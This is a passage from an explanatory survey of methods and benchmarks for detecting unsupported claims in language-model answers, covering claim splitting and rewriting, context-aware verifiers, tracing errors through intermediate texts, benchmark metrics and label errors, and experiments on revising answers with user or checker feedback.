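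### Rewriting claims to stand alone

FActScore's successors mostly tried to restore lost context by rewriting the claims. SAFE (2024) does this in a separate step after splitting the text into claims, replacing pronouns and vague descriptions with names. It would probably turn "He resigned two years later" into "Tom Avery resigned two years later", which identifies the man but may still leave the year unclear.

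FActScore measures only precision, so an answer consisting of one true fact scores 100%. SAFE also measures recall. It sets a target number of facts, *K*, and calculates recall as the number of supported facts divided by *K*, up to a maximum of 1. It then combines precision and recall into an F1 score. With *K* set to 3, an answer that said only "Tom Avery became director of the Harwick Museum" would have a precision of 1, a recall of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.5. The choice of *K* is somewhat arbitrary, since it depends on how much a user wants to know.

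VeriScore, also from 2024, extracts only claims that evidence could verify and rewrites them during extraction. It emphasizes details of time and place, so it should be better at turning "two years later" into a date. Its window covers three sentences before the target and one after, whereas Magomere and colleagues chose equal numbers before and after.

Gunjal and Durrett's *Molecular Facts* addresses the opposite risk of adding too much. The paper proposes that a claim contain only enough detail to identify the right person or thing. "Tom Avery, the museum director" may be enough to distinguish him from another Tom Avery. Adding his appointment date and the free entry would give the verifier more details to reject, even if the resignation itself were true.

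Claimify, the method introduced in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, selects sentences with checkable content, resolves ambiguity, and then extracts claims. It extracts a claim only when confidence in the interpretation is high, so it should leave out the sentence above that has two possible resignation dates.

Rewriting can introduce new errors. In their TriQua experiments, Liu and colleagues had two language models judge the claims extracted from 200 long GPT-4 answers. According to one judge, 98.0% of VeriScore's claims could stand alone, versus 95.4% of TriQua's. But the original text entailed only 97.0% of VeriScore's claims, compared with 98.5% of TriQua's. The researchers also inspected the claims themselves and found that VeriScore sometimes added information that wasn't in the text.

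### Using larger units

The lost context can also be a condition, and TriQua tries to preserve conditions by using a larger unit. For example, the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments" loses both its conditions when it is reduced to the atomic fact "France has a population of 64.5 million." VeriScore keeps both conditions in one claim, but then a wrong year makes the whole claim count as wrong.

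TriQua represents the sentence as a base triple (France, has population of, 64.5 million) with two qualifiers, one for the year and one for the exclusion. The verifier sees the whole structure and marks the parts that are wrong. The triple and each qualifier then count as separate units:

TriQuaScore = number of supported units / number of units

Repeated units count once. If only the year is wrong, the French example scores 2/3, while VeriScore would give it zero. The claim about Avery would have one triple for the resignation and one qualifier for 2013. If he had resigned in 2014, the claim would score 1/2.

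On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by about 0.08 on average, compared with about 0.09 for VeriScore. The gain was small, but it held with all five language models that Liu and colleagues tried. Biographies are also full of names, dates and jobs, which fit TriQua's structure well. Qualifiers don't identify who "he" is, so TriQua still has to rewrite pronouns during extraction, using the user's question and the preceding text.

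For short claims that came with their evidence, checking each claim directly, without splitting it, worked best. With the larger of two Qwen models, direct checking reached an F1 of 86.2% and TriQua 85.9%. With the smaller model, the scores were 87.6% and 83.5%. TriQua rejects a claim if any part fails, so one overly strict judgement is enough to make it reject a true claim.

Splitting seems more useful for whole answers. When Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini look for unsupported passages without splitting the answer or the source, F1 for flagging answers was 0.727, compared with 0.776 for the full RT4CHART. This version was also far worse at marking which words were unsupported (0.081 against 0.404).

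### Judging a sentence in its context

Another option is to leave the sentence alone and give the verifier the text around it. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier to do this in *ContextCheck*. Its input is the source document, the sentence being checked, and all earlier sentences of the answer. In their example, "Its body is made of titanium" follows two sentences about a pair of phones. The verifier has to work out that "its" refers to "the former" in the previous sentence, and that "the former" is the Stellar Pro, before it can look up the material.

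For the Avery answer, the verifier would receive "He resigned two years later" along with the two sentences before it. It should check the claim about Avery against sentence 5 of the source. But ContextCheck's input doesn't include the user's question. If the whole reply had been "He resigned in 2013", the verifier would have had no name for "he", although the question contained one.

Yin and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and trained it on 96,000 examples from three sources:

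- **Dialogue summaries (6,000).** Six models summarized broadcast interviews and city council meetings, with instructions to make the sentences refer to one another. GPT-4.1 picked out the sentences that depended on context. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 then labelled each one, and the researchers kept those on which all three agreed. (An appendix describes this as majority voting instead.)
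- **RAGTruth (8,000).** These are answers, summaries and descriptions of data that already had human labels. The researchers kept a response only if at least one of its sentences depended on context.
- **ClearCheck (82,000).** These are single sentences that need no context. Because some of the original labels were wrong, one model defended the existing label, another labelled the sentence without seeing it, and GPT-5 settled disagreements.

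About 85% of the training examples teach ordinary checking, and the rest come from material chosen because it depends on context. The labels are "attributable", "not attributable" and "contradicted", though the researchers combine the last two when calculating scores. They trained one version of the checker to give only the label (Direct) and another to write out its reasoning first (CoT, for chain of thought).

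They also built three test sets of context-dependent sentences. For the interview and meeting sets, they used new documents and kept a sentence only if GPT-5 and the three earlier labelling models all gave it the same label. Three people then checked 120 of these labels, and the majority agreed with 118 of them. The third set reuses RAGTruth's human labels.

GPT-5 rewrote each sentence to be self-contained, and a correct verdict on the original counted only if the verifier was also right about the rewritten version. The table gives macro F1 in percent.

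| Test set | ContextCheck-Direct | HallOumi | Best of the other open checkers | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews (623 sentences) | 91.4 | 80.1 | 78.3 (MiniCheck) | 91.7 |
| Council meetings (233) | 92.2 | 79.7 | 71.6 (MiniCheck) | 89.9 |
| RAGTruth (654) | 83.6 | 76.9 | 79.5 (LettuceDetect) | 85.1 |
| Average of 14 standard datasets | 73.2 | 70.5 | 72.8 (ClearCheck) | 75.7 |

HallOumi labels all the sentences of an answer in one pass. ContextCheck's reported gain of over 10 points on the context-dependent sets is its average lead over HallOumi, which works out to 10.2 points. ContextCheck leads the best open checker on each set by 11.3 points for interviews, 12.5 for meetings and only 4.1 for RAGTruth. GPT-4.1's scores on the interview and meeting sets are probably too high, because it helped choose the labels.

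On the 14 standard datasets, which mostly contain single sentences, ContextCheck-CoT and ClearCheck nearly tied, averaging 73.5% and 72.8%. Writing out the reasoning raised scores slightly on these datasets but lowered them on the context-dependent sets, where ContextCheck-CoT scored 88.0%, 88.5% and 80.2%.

On the council meetings, context accounted for only about 3.6 points of ContextCheck's 12.5-point lead. Another version of Direct, trained without the earlier sentences, still scored 88.6%. Giving the other checkers clearer sentences made little difference. On the interviews, MiniCheck scored 81.8% on the original sentences under ordinary scoring and 82.2% on GPT-5's rewritten versions.

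Much of the remaining lead probably comes from training on material very similar to the tests. The interview and meeting sentences in the training and test sets came from the same collections, and mostly the same models labelled them. However, ContextCheck-Direct also led 91.4% to 81.4% on 629 context-dependent medical sentences without any specifically medical training, so some of what it learned carries over to new subjects.

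Judging in context is also fast. A pipeline that resolved pronouns with a small program and then ran ClearCheck took 340 seconds on the interview set and scored 72.4%. ContextCheck-Direct took 317 seconds on the same hardware. Rewriting each sentence with a large model would add a second call per sentence.

Judging claims in context looks like the better choice when the source document is fixed. A checker that has to search the web still needs to rewrite the claim as a self-contained query, but it could then give the verifier the original sentence with its context.

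### Tracing a claim through several stages

Some assistants write intermediate texts before the final answer, such as summaries of each part of a long document that they then combine. If the final answer contains an error, a developer needs to know which stage introduced it.

Microsoft's *VeriTrail* is a research method that traces the claims in a final answer back through the texts that led to it. It treats the process as a graph in which each text points to the texts written from it. VeriTrail extracts the claims with Claimify, then works backwards from the answer one stage at a time. At each stage, a language model picks sentences that bear on the claim from the previous stage's texts and judges the claim "Fully Supported", "Not Fully Supported" or "Inconclusive". The model picks sentences by number, and the program discards any number that doesn't exist, so the trail can't contain invented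 evidence.

The verdict determines where VeriTrail searches next. If the claim has support so far, or the verdict is inconclusive, it searches only the inputs of the texts that supplied evidence. If the claim lacks support, it searches the inputs of every text it has just checked, in case it missed evidence. It stops at the original source, or after a set number of unsupported verdicts in a row.

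In one of Microsoft's examples, the final answer includes the claim that lawmakers have tried to address the cost of diabetes supplies in the US. VeriTrail traces this claim through three intermediate texts to a quotation about a North Carolina bill to cap insulin prices. In another example, the final answer includes the claim that the difficulty of repairing electric-car batteries contributes to slow car sales in China. Neither of the two stages before the answer fully supports this claim, so VeriTrail locates the error in the final answer.

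Suppose the assistant had first made notes on the museum's history and written "Avery: director 2011, resigned 2013". The notes would fully support the claim about his resignation, but the history page would not. VeriTrail should then trace the error to the notes, and the developer would know to fix the note-taking step. A checker that compared the answer only with the history page would find the same error but not show where it began.

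Microsoft tested VeriTrail on summaries of novels and on questions about news articles, where one dataset averaged more than 114,000 texts per graph. Microsoft reports that VeriTrail detected unsupported claims better than the other methods tested, as measured by balanced accuracy (the average recall over the classes) and macro F1, except that it didn't have the best macro F1 with one Mistral model. Tracing requires the product to save every intermediate text, so a developer can't trace an answer after those texts are gone.

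## Benchmark tests of checkers

A benchmark score depends on the checker, but also on where the errors came from, who labelled them and how the researchers count mistakes.

### Real errors and planted errors

For some benchmarks, people compare existing text with a source and label what the source doesn't support. *MiniCheck* introduced LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 such datasets, including news summaries, meeting summaries and long answers to questions. Each item has a document, a claim and a label for whether the document supports the claim. In one of the datasets, RAGTruth, annotators marked the unsupported words in model answers.

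Other researchers plant errors in correct answers. *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) did this for code, structured documents and the output of programming tools. A language model proposed a small replacement and a program inserted it, so the researchers knew exactly where the error was. In `torch.cuda.set_active_device(gpu)`, for example, only the function name `set_active_device` is invented. Roughly half of the attempted edits to code passed the automatic checks, which rejected edits that changed too much of the answer or used a supposedly invented name that already appeared in the evidence.

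Planting errors takes little work and gives exact labels, but planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. The detector that Kovács and colleagues trained reached an F1 of 0.974 when flagging which answers about Wikipedia pages contained planted errors, but only 0.818 on RAGTruth. It had trained on planted errors from the same generator, so it may have learned their style. F1 also depends on the share of answers that contain an error, which is about half in the planted set.

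### F1, macro F1 and span F1

Suppose a benchmark has 100 claims, of which 20 are unsupported, and a checker flags 24.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims (20) | 16 | 4 |
| Supported claims (80) | 8 | 72 |

Precision is 16/24, or 67%, and recall is 16/20, or 80%. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

This is the F1 for unsupported claims. The F1 for supported claims is 0.92, and macro F1 is the average of the two, about 0.83. LLM-AggreFact instead uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims that the checker catches and the share of supported claims that it keeps. Here those shares are 80% and 90%, so balanced accuracy is 85%.

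F1 depends on how common errors are. A checker that flags every claim always has a balanced accuracy of 50%, but its F1 for unsupported claims would be 0.33 on this benchmark and 0.67 on one where half the claims are unsupported.

Span F1 measures whether the checker marked the right words, usually by counting characters. If a checker marks all 33 characters of `torch.cuda.set_active_device(gpu)` when only the 17 in the function name are wrong, its recall is 100%, its precision is 52% and its span F1 is 0.68. A metric that scores whole answers would count the same flag as fully correct.

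### The strongest checkers

The top-scoring models on LLM-AggreFact are decision models, which choose from a fixed set of answers and give a probability instead of writing text. As of 15 November 2026, Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max had the highest published average balanced accuracy (79.5%), followed by Cloudflare's Clef (79.0%), Perplexity's Decider v1.2 and TypeSafe's Jev (both 78.7%), and Liquid AI's d1-ultra (78.5%). Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report these figures in *GauntletScore*, along with 79.51% for their own system, which their company sells. The system combines two decision models with a general-purpose frontier model and counts a contradiction only when two of the three agree.

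GauntletScore's lead of 0.06 points over nimble-v4-max means very little, since GauntletScore's 95% interval runs from 78.5% to 80.5%. The lead also comes entirely from one dataset, AggreFact-CNN. On the other ten datasets, nimble-v4-max averages 80.6% and GauntletScore 79.8%.

Comparing the kinds of model is more useful. Hobbs and Hinson ran each of their three models, which they do not name, alone on a sample of 2,992 claims.

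| Checker | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

The frontier model's balanced accuracy was at most two points higher than the decision models'. But it caught about 12 more of every 100 unsupported claims and wrongly flagged about 10 more of every 100 supported ones. Part of this difference may come from the cutoff, which was 50% for every model but could be raised by a developer.

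Specialised checkers are much cheaper than frontier models. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* puts the cost of checking the benchmark at up to $100 with GPT-4 and as little as $1 with a small model. Prices have since changed, but a long answer still needs many calls. A developer can also combine the two kinds. On the full test set, GauntletScore's two decision models both classified 5,911 claims as supported with high confidence, and 98.7% of these classifications were correct. The system sent only the remaining claims, 80% of the total, to the frontier model.

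Small checkers have trailed large models by more on claims that require combining several facts. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that MiniCheck, with 7 billion parameters, did noticeably worse than OpenAI's o1 on two datasets of such claims. Training a small model on synthetic examples of multi-step reasoning improved its results on these datasets without worsening them on others. The paper also found that adding a few worked examples to the prompt improved the results of 11 of the 12 general models tested. LLM-AggreFact's maintainers test models without such examples, so the leaderboard probably understates what general models can do.

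Kovács and colleagues compared checkers on RAGTruth, where the task is often to flag whole answers. RAG-HAT, a specialised system with 8 billion parameters, had the highest F1 in the comparison, at 83.9%. Kovács and colleagues' own model, with 2 billion parameters, scored 81.8%. GPT-4 scored 63.4%, but that result dates from 2024 and is weak evidence about current frontier models.

FACTS, a suite of tests from Google DeepMind, ranks models by the accuracy of their own answers, so its rankings don't show which model is the best checker. When Google DeepMind (2024) launched the part that tests answers against a supplied document, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, at 83.6%. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a wider suite with separate tests of images, memorized facts, search and supplied documents, and an overall score that averages accuracy across the four.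 According to Google DeepMind (2025), Kaggle runs the tests and keeps some questions private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

### Mistakes in the labels

The differences between leading checkers are smaller than the error rate in some labels. Seo and colleagues sampled 1,749 claims from 14 benchmarks, including all of LLM-AggreFact's datasets. They ran four language models on the claims and selected 344 where a model disagreed with the label and three LLM judges approved its reasoning. Two people then reviewed each of these claims.

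The reviewers found that 117 of the labels were wrong and 159 of the claims were ambiguous. Only 68 of the disagreements were clearly model errors. After the researchers corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous claims, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth among nine checkers. This procedure favours language models somewhat, because people reviewed a label only if a model had disagreed with it. The labels therefore still contain mistakes that people and models share.

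AggreFact-CNN changed the most among the datasets from LLM-AggreFact, with the number of sampled claims labeled "unsupported" falling from 47 to 21. This makes GauntletScore's lead on that dataset harder to interpret, because the lead depends on GauntletScore catching 33 of 57 supposedly unsupported claims, while decision model A caught 21.

Seo and colleagues first removed about 42% of the statements they collected because a language model judged them ambiguous or unverifiable when read alone. One was "This is not considered overpopulation", where it is unclear what "this" refers to. Removing such statements makes the labels cleaner, but it also excludes the cases where a context-aware checker should have the biggest advantage. ContextCheck's lead over other open checkers, for example, was far larger on sentences that researchers had chosen because they depend on context.

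### Finding the error inside an answer

To correct an answer, a developer needs to know what is wrong with it. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can list every unsupported detail in a summary.

The FINAL benchmark uses a sentence to describe each error instead of highlighting words. One summary gives 39 as the age of both Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin, but the source gives Armstrong's age as 38. Highlighting "both 39 years old" wouldn't show whose age is wrong.

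Peisakhovsky and colleagues began with 1,650 summaries from DeFacto, a dataset in which annotators had explained the errors. They rewrote the explanations so that each described one error, and excluded summaries that were almost entirely made up. They then had a language model suggest errors that the annotators had missed, and reviewed its suggestions themselves. This raised the number of identified errors from 1,627 to 2,131. They found errors in 128 of the 500 summaries that DeFacto listed as correct. The finished benchmark has 1,405 summaries.

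The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. GPT-4o also served as the judge, matching each model's list of errors with the human list. Compared with human matching, the judge's precision was 0.95 and its recall 0.92.

| Method | Average F1 of the four models | F1 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| With worked examples | 0.54 | 0.56 |
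| Reasoning before answering | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Splitting into atomic facts first | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Deciding first whether there is any error | 0.54 | 0.61 |

The best score was therefore 0.67. All four models date from 2024, so current models would probably do better.

The models missed more errors when they first had to decide whether a summary contained any, because they judged too many flawed summaries to be error-free. Average recall was 0.42, compared with 0.57 when they reasoned and listed errors straight away. Even their yes-or-no verdicts were better when the researchers asked for a list of errors and counted any non-empty list as a "yes". Listing errors may make the model read more thoroughly.

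The researchers then examined 150 missed errors from each model. For all four, the most common kind was a detail that was true but absent from the source. For example, a source mentions a Japanese spacecraft that landed on an asteroid, and the summary correctly names the asteroid as Ryugu, although the name isn't in the source.

The likely reason is that the model learned the fact in training and doesn't detect that the source omits it. When asked how likely these details were to be true, the model usually gave a probability near 1. People then replaced the details with similar but false ones, such as a different British city in place of London. The source supported neither version, so a checker that relied only on the source should have treated them the same. But the model caught the false details 88.1% of the time. A second attempt at the original details would probably have caught some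 of them too, since the model had missed all of them the first time, but far fewer than that.

A general model told to check whether a source supports a claim partly checks whether the claim is true instead. For example, if a summary of a patient's record adds the usual dose of a drug, the checker may accept the dose because it is normal, even though the record doesn't give one.

The models also raised false alarms. In a sample of 100 from each model, the most common causes were failing to draw an inference that the source allowed and flagging something the summary had left out, even though the models had been instructed to check only facts in the summary.

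### Long sources

Checkers can also miss evidence that is in the source. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) hid the evidence for each claim in unrelated text, the Wikipedia article on llamas. They placed the evidence at 11 positions from beginning to end and used four total text lengths, from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They tested five open models on three datasets, and also ran each model on the claim alone and on the claim with only its evidence.

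The table shows the accuracy of three of the models on FEVEROUS, one of the datasets. Ranges run from the lowest to the highest accuracy across the four lengths.

| Model | Claim alone | Claim and evidence only | Evidence at the start | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.69–0.75 | 0.52–0.63 | 0.67–0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.83–0.84 | 0.71–0.83 | 0.79–0.82 |
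| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.80–0.84 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.70–0.81 |

When the evidence was in the middle of 16,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B was right 52% of the time, which is close to guessing and worse than its 62% with no evidence. The larger models lost much less accuracy.

Averaged over all positions, accuracy generally fell as the text got longer, though not steadily. Both Qwen3 models did worst at about 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at 8,000. Length may matter more in real use. Unrelated text, such as an article about llamas, is easy to ignore, but a real source contains other passages on the same subject that could mislead the checker.

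Hobbs and Hinson found a similar pattern with real documents. Decision model A's balanced accuracy was 80.2% when the source had fewer than 200 words and 74.7% when it had 800 or more. The long documents come from a somewhat different mix of datasets, so length may not explain the whole drop.

One remedy is to put the most relevant passages at the beginning or end of the input. Another is to show the verifier only a few passages, as Gerner, Madvil and colleagues (2025) did in *ORION Grounded in Context* with a small model that reads 512 tokens at a time. Their system, developed at Deepchecks, where they work, reached an F1 of 0.83 for flagging whole answers on RAGTruth, close to RAG-HAT's score.

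### Code and tool output

Kovács and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5 with 2 billion parameters to mark unsupported text in several kinds of answer. They compared it with gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model not specially trained for the task.

| Source of the answers | Span F1, trained detector | Span F1, gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.602 | 0.177 |
| Tool output | 0.719 | 0.331 |
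| Research papers | 0.749 | 0.602 |
| README files | 0.866 | 0.666 |
| Wikipedia pages | 0.817 | 0.658 |
| PsiloQA (questions in 14 languages) | 0.732 | – |
| RAGTruth | 0.574 | – |
| All test examples | 0.689 | – |

The code examples came from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs and their fixes. Each example has a request, the relevant files and a proposed fix, which may contain a planted error. The researchers also added the definitions of functions the fix used, including those from outside libraries. Without these definitions, a checker couldn't tell an invented function from a real one it hadn't seen.

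Checkers built for prose perform poorly here because they test whether a statement repeats or paraphrases something in the source. A correct fix is new code, so it isn't in the source. It is supported by the request, which describes what the code should do, and by the files that show which functions exist. LettuceDetect-large, a detector trained on prose, had a span F1 of only 0.17. MiniCheck flagged every bad answer, but its precision was 0.50 on a test set where 50.3% of the answers were bad, so its F1 of 0.67 is what it would get by flagging everything.

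Large general models made the same mistake. The best of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra, reached a span F1 of 0.22 with a prompt tailored to code. It found 59% of the wrong text, but only 13% of what it marked was wrong.

The trained detector's remaining errors on code often involved mismatches with the user's intent. For example, a fix might look normal because it uses a real field name, but the wrong one for the request. In tool output, a typical error was one wrong version number or filename in an otherwise accurate answer.

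The detector's advantage is probably smaller on real mistakes, because it was trained on tens of thousands of planted errors similar to those in the test, although the test code came from different projects. The researchers reviewed all 2,038 code examples in the test set and kept 2,015, but they relied on automatic checks for the other new sources. They warn that the benchmark doesn't measure how often such errors occur in practice.

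### When splitting claims helps

Splitting should help when a broad claim contains one wrong detail, which a verifier may overlook if the evidence strongly supports the rest, as *CREDENCE* (2026) explains. On AggreFact-CNN, GauntletScore was right about 15 claims that decision model A got wrong, and in eight of them the difference came from reading a summary one sentence at a time. (AI agents made this count, and nobody checked it.)

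Some studies report gains from splitting claims into parts before checking them, and others report losses. Hu, Long and Wang (2025) investigated why in *Decomposition Dilemmas*. They classified the errors that arise during splitting and found a trade-off between the accuracy it adds and the noise it introduces. *Reasoning-CV* (2025), which cites their work, points out that after a bad split the final verdict can be wrong even if the verifier judges every part correctly. For example, splitting "The bridge closed because of high winds" into "The bridge closed" and "There were high winds" loses the cause, and both parts could be true of a bridge that closed for repairs.

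The gain from splitting a claim into parts also depends on finding the right evidence for each part. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised F1 by about 0.06 on one dataset when each part came with its own evidence, but hardly changed the result when every part came with the same evidence as the whole claim. On another dataset, MMM-Fact, splitting without separate evidence lowered macro F1 by about 0.07.

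Studies of numerical claims also disagree on whether splitting claims helps. *QuanTemp* (2024) found that splitting helped, especially with partly correct claims, for which it retrieved better evidence. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting lowered accuracy because some sub-questions were about side issues and distracted the model. The model in that study also generated several lines of reasoning for each claim, which already covered different aspects of it, so splitting could add little.

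When a checker splits an answer into parts, badly worded parts may be a lesser problem. For *VetScore* (2026), a checker for long veterinary answers, people examined 120 splits and found faults in 11, but correcting them barely changed the scores.

Splitting is therefore most promising when the checker can search for evidence on each claim. For short claims with the evidence already supplied, *MiniCheck* found no consistent gain from splitting, much as in the TriQua experiments, and splitting raised the cost two- to fourfold.

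### From the benchmark to live traffic

A checker's flags, like users' flags, are less reliable when errors are rare, and errors are usually rarer in a real product than on a benchmark. If 50 of 1,000 claims were unsupported and the checkers kept the rates that Hobbs and Hinson measured, decision model A would catch 34 of the unsupported claims and wrongly flag about 100 supported ones, for a precision of 25%. The frontier model would catch 40 and wrongly flag about 193, for a precision of 17%. On a benchmark where half the claims are unsupported, the same rates would give precisions of 87% and 80%.

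The two models' balanced accuracy differs by only one point, yet the frontier model finds six more errors and raises 93 more false alarms. The extra false alarms may be acceptable for a drug label but a nuisance in a chat app, where they add up over a long answer.

Those rates may not hold for other kinds of text. LLM-AggreFact's average gives each dataset equal weight, while a product for lawyers or programmers may check almost no text of those kinds. GauntletScore's balanced accuracy ranged from 60% on ExpertQA, a set of questions from specialists, to 91% on REVEAL, a set of reasoning chains. The benchmark also supplies the evidence, which a live checker often has to search for. Hobbs and Hinson had to turn off their system's search function during the test. The test labels are also public, so a model may have been trained on them.

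A developer can measure a checker's real accuracy by having people label a random sample of the product's claims, reading each one in its conversation. The sample has to include claims that the checker passed, because any errors the checker missed are among them. It also has to be large, because if 5% of claims are unsupported, 1,000 labelled claims contain only about 50 errors. A checker that caught 40 of them would have a measured recall of 80%, but its true recall could easily be anywhere from about 69% to 91%.

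## Experiments on revising a single answer

To test whether feedback from a checker or a user helps a model correct errors, researchers have the model revise a faulty answer with the feedback and, separately, without it. They count how many errors the model fixes in each case. The revision without feedback matters because the model may notice an error just by rereading the answer.

Every answer in such a test is faulty, so the test can't show how often a revision spoils a correct one. Let *r* be the share of wrong answers that a revision fixes, *h* the share of correct answers that it spoils, and *e* the share of answers that are wrong, as before. If the model revises every answer, then

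change in accuracy = *er* − (1 − *e*)*h*

With *e* at 5% and *r* at 86%, revision lowers accuracy if it spoils more than about 4.5% of correct answers. If the model revises only the answers that users flagged in the earlier example, about 51% of which were wrong, revision lowers accuracy only if it spoils more than about 90% of the correct ones. A flag can therefore be valuable even if the user doesn't indicate how to fix the answer.

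### Written corrections for summaries

Summarization researchers collected written corrections before chat assistants were common. *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (Liu, Deb and colleagues, 2023) presented DeFacto, a dataset of corrected news summaries. According to the 2022 preprint of the same title, annotators compared each summary, written by the PEGASUS model, with its source. If the source didn't support the summary, the annotator recorded whether the error distorted the source or added to it, explained the error, wrote an instruction for fixing it and edited the summary.

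The researchers used the DeFacto data for two tasks, editing summaries based on human feedback and generating the feedback itself. Models trained on the data made summaries more consistent with their sources. Nobody checked whether the sources were true, so this result only concerns statements that the sources don't support. *Personalized Abstractive Summarization by Tri-agent Generation Pipeline* (2023) later used DeFacto's 701 training examples to train a model to write instructions for a second model to follow.

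When Peisakhovsky and colleagues reused DeFacto for their benchmark, they found that some explanations were vague or incomplete, some merged several errors, and others contained irrelevant information. The annotators who wrote these explanations were following a set procedure, so users typing a quick complaint will probably be less clear.

### Planted errors and real complaints

Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models. They took 500 difficult questions from real users, mostly about software, maths and logic, and answers from OpenAI's o3. Gemini 3 Flash then inserted four kinds of error into the answers, changing as little text as possible, which gave 2,000 faulty answers. Gemini 3 Flash (the "large" model) and Qwen3-8B (the "small" model) revised these answers. The table shows the share of errors fixed without feedback and with feedback that gave the solution.

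| Planted error | Example | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed cause | Raising interest rates caused the inflation, when inflation caused the rise | 86.6% → 97.2% | 52.6% → 78.9% |
| Missing detail | A command meant to delete inactive users deletes all users | 85.0% → 94.9% | 47.5% → 79.1% |
| Swapped name | The answer names the wrong software library | 85.1% → 94.8% | 47.4% → 83.1% |
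| Reversed logic | Installation goes ahead only if the user is not an administrator | 88.5% → 95.5% | 49.4% → 82.1% |
| Average | | 86.3% → 95.6% | 49.2% → 80.8% |

The paper's main text gives the small model's averages as 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with it. The table gives different averages, which match its four rows, so the table's figures are probably the right ones. The gain is more than 30 points in both cases.

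Many of these errors are faults in code or reasoning, so the results don't directly measure factual accuracy. Human annotators agreed that 92.2% of 64 sampled answers were wrong after the change. For creative writing, the figure was only 59.4% of 32 answers, so the researchers left that category out of the main results.

Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the feedback, with instructions to imitate a user typing quickly. More detailed feedback led to more fixes.

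| Feedback | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| States that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Names the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Gives the solution | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Telling the model only that its answer was wrong helped on average, even though the researchers had already told it to look for inaccuracies in the version without feedback. It didn't help with every kind of error. In one breakdown, the large model fixed 84.8% of reversed causes without feedback and 79.6% when told only that the answer was wrong. That drop could be chance, because the two less detailed levels of feedback used about 100 answers for each kind of error.

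For a more realistic test, the researchers took 1,000 complaints from real conversations in ShareLM, a collection of public chat datasets. They kept only complaints that a model classified as relevant to anyone asking the same question. The large model resolved 89% of them with feedback and 70% without, while the small model resolved 53% with feedback and 26% without.

These percentages measure how many complaints the revisions addressed, whether or not the complaints were correct. If a user wrongly insisted that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1923, a revision that agreed would count as a success. The version without feedback is also at a disadvantage, because the model has to guess what the user will complain about.

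An LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, decided whether each revision had fixed the problem. It agreed well with human annotators on planted errors (Cohen's kappa of 0.81), but kappa was only 0.24 on real conversations. Kappa can be low despite frequent agreement if nearly all the labels are the same, but 0.24 is still weak support for the exact percentages.

The gain may be real despite the weak agreement. Suppose the judge recognizes 80% of real fixes and wrongly counts 40% of failures as fixes, whether or not the model had feedback. A true gap of 50 points would then look like a gap of 20, because the observed gap is the true one multiplied by 0.8 − 0.4. But the judge's error rates may differ between the two versions. It might wrongly accept a failed revision more often when the revision echoes the user's complaint, which would exaggerate the benefit of feedback. The results on planted errors make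 it likely that feedback also helps in real conversations, but the size of the gain there is uncertain.

### Judges that prefer the uncorrected answer

Developers often choose between revisions by asking an LLM judge which is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare revisions without showing it the feedback. It often chose the ones made without feedback, even though they fixed fewer errors.

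That preference isn't always a mistake, since both revisions may have fixed the error and one may be better written. The researchers therefore looked separately at pairs in which only the revision made with feedback fixed the error.

| Revisions compared | All pairs: judge preferred with / without feedback | Only the feedback version fixed it: judge chose the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, planted errors | 27.2% / 37.8% | 54.6% of 205 |
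| Small model, planted errors | 51.2% / 34.3% | 80.8% of 574 |
| Large model, real complaints | 32.5% / 55.4% | 34.0% of 215 |
| Small model, real complaints | 35.0% / 51.8% | 54.0% of 274 |

The remaining verdicts in the middle column were ties. The last two rows depend on the verdicts about real complaints, which were only weakly validated, so some of the supposed fixes may not be real. The planted errors provide stronger evidence. For those errors, the judge failed to choose the corrected answer in 45.4% of the large model's pairs.

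The judge could recognize planted errors when it compared o3's original answers with the corrupted versions, choosing the original at least 96.6% of the time for every kind of error. But those pairs differed in only one small detail, while two full revisions differ in many ways. Revisions made without feedback contained a larger share of stylistic changes, and the judge seems to have favored these changes.

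In another experiment, the large model revised an answer without feedback, failed to fix it, and then revised it again. In 123 cases, the second revision fixed the error with feedback but not without it. The judge chose the fixed answer in only 34.2% of those cases.

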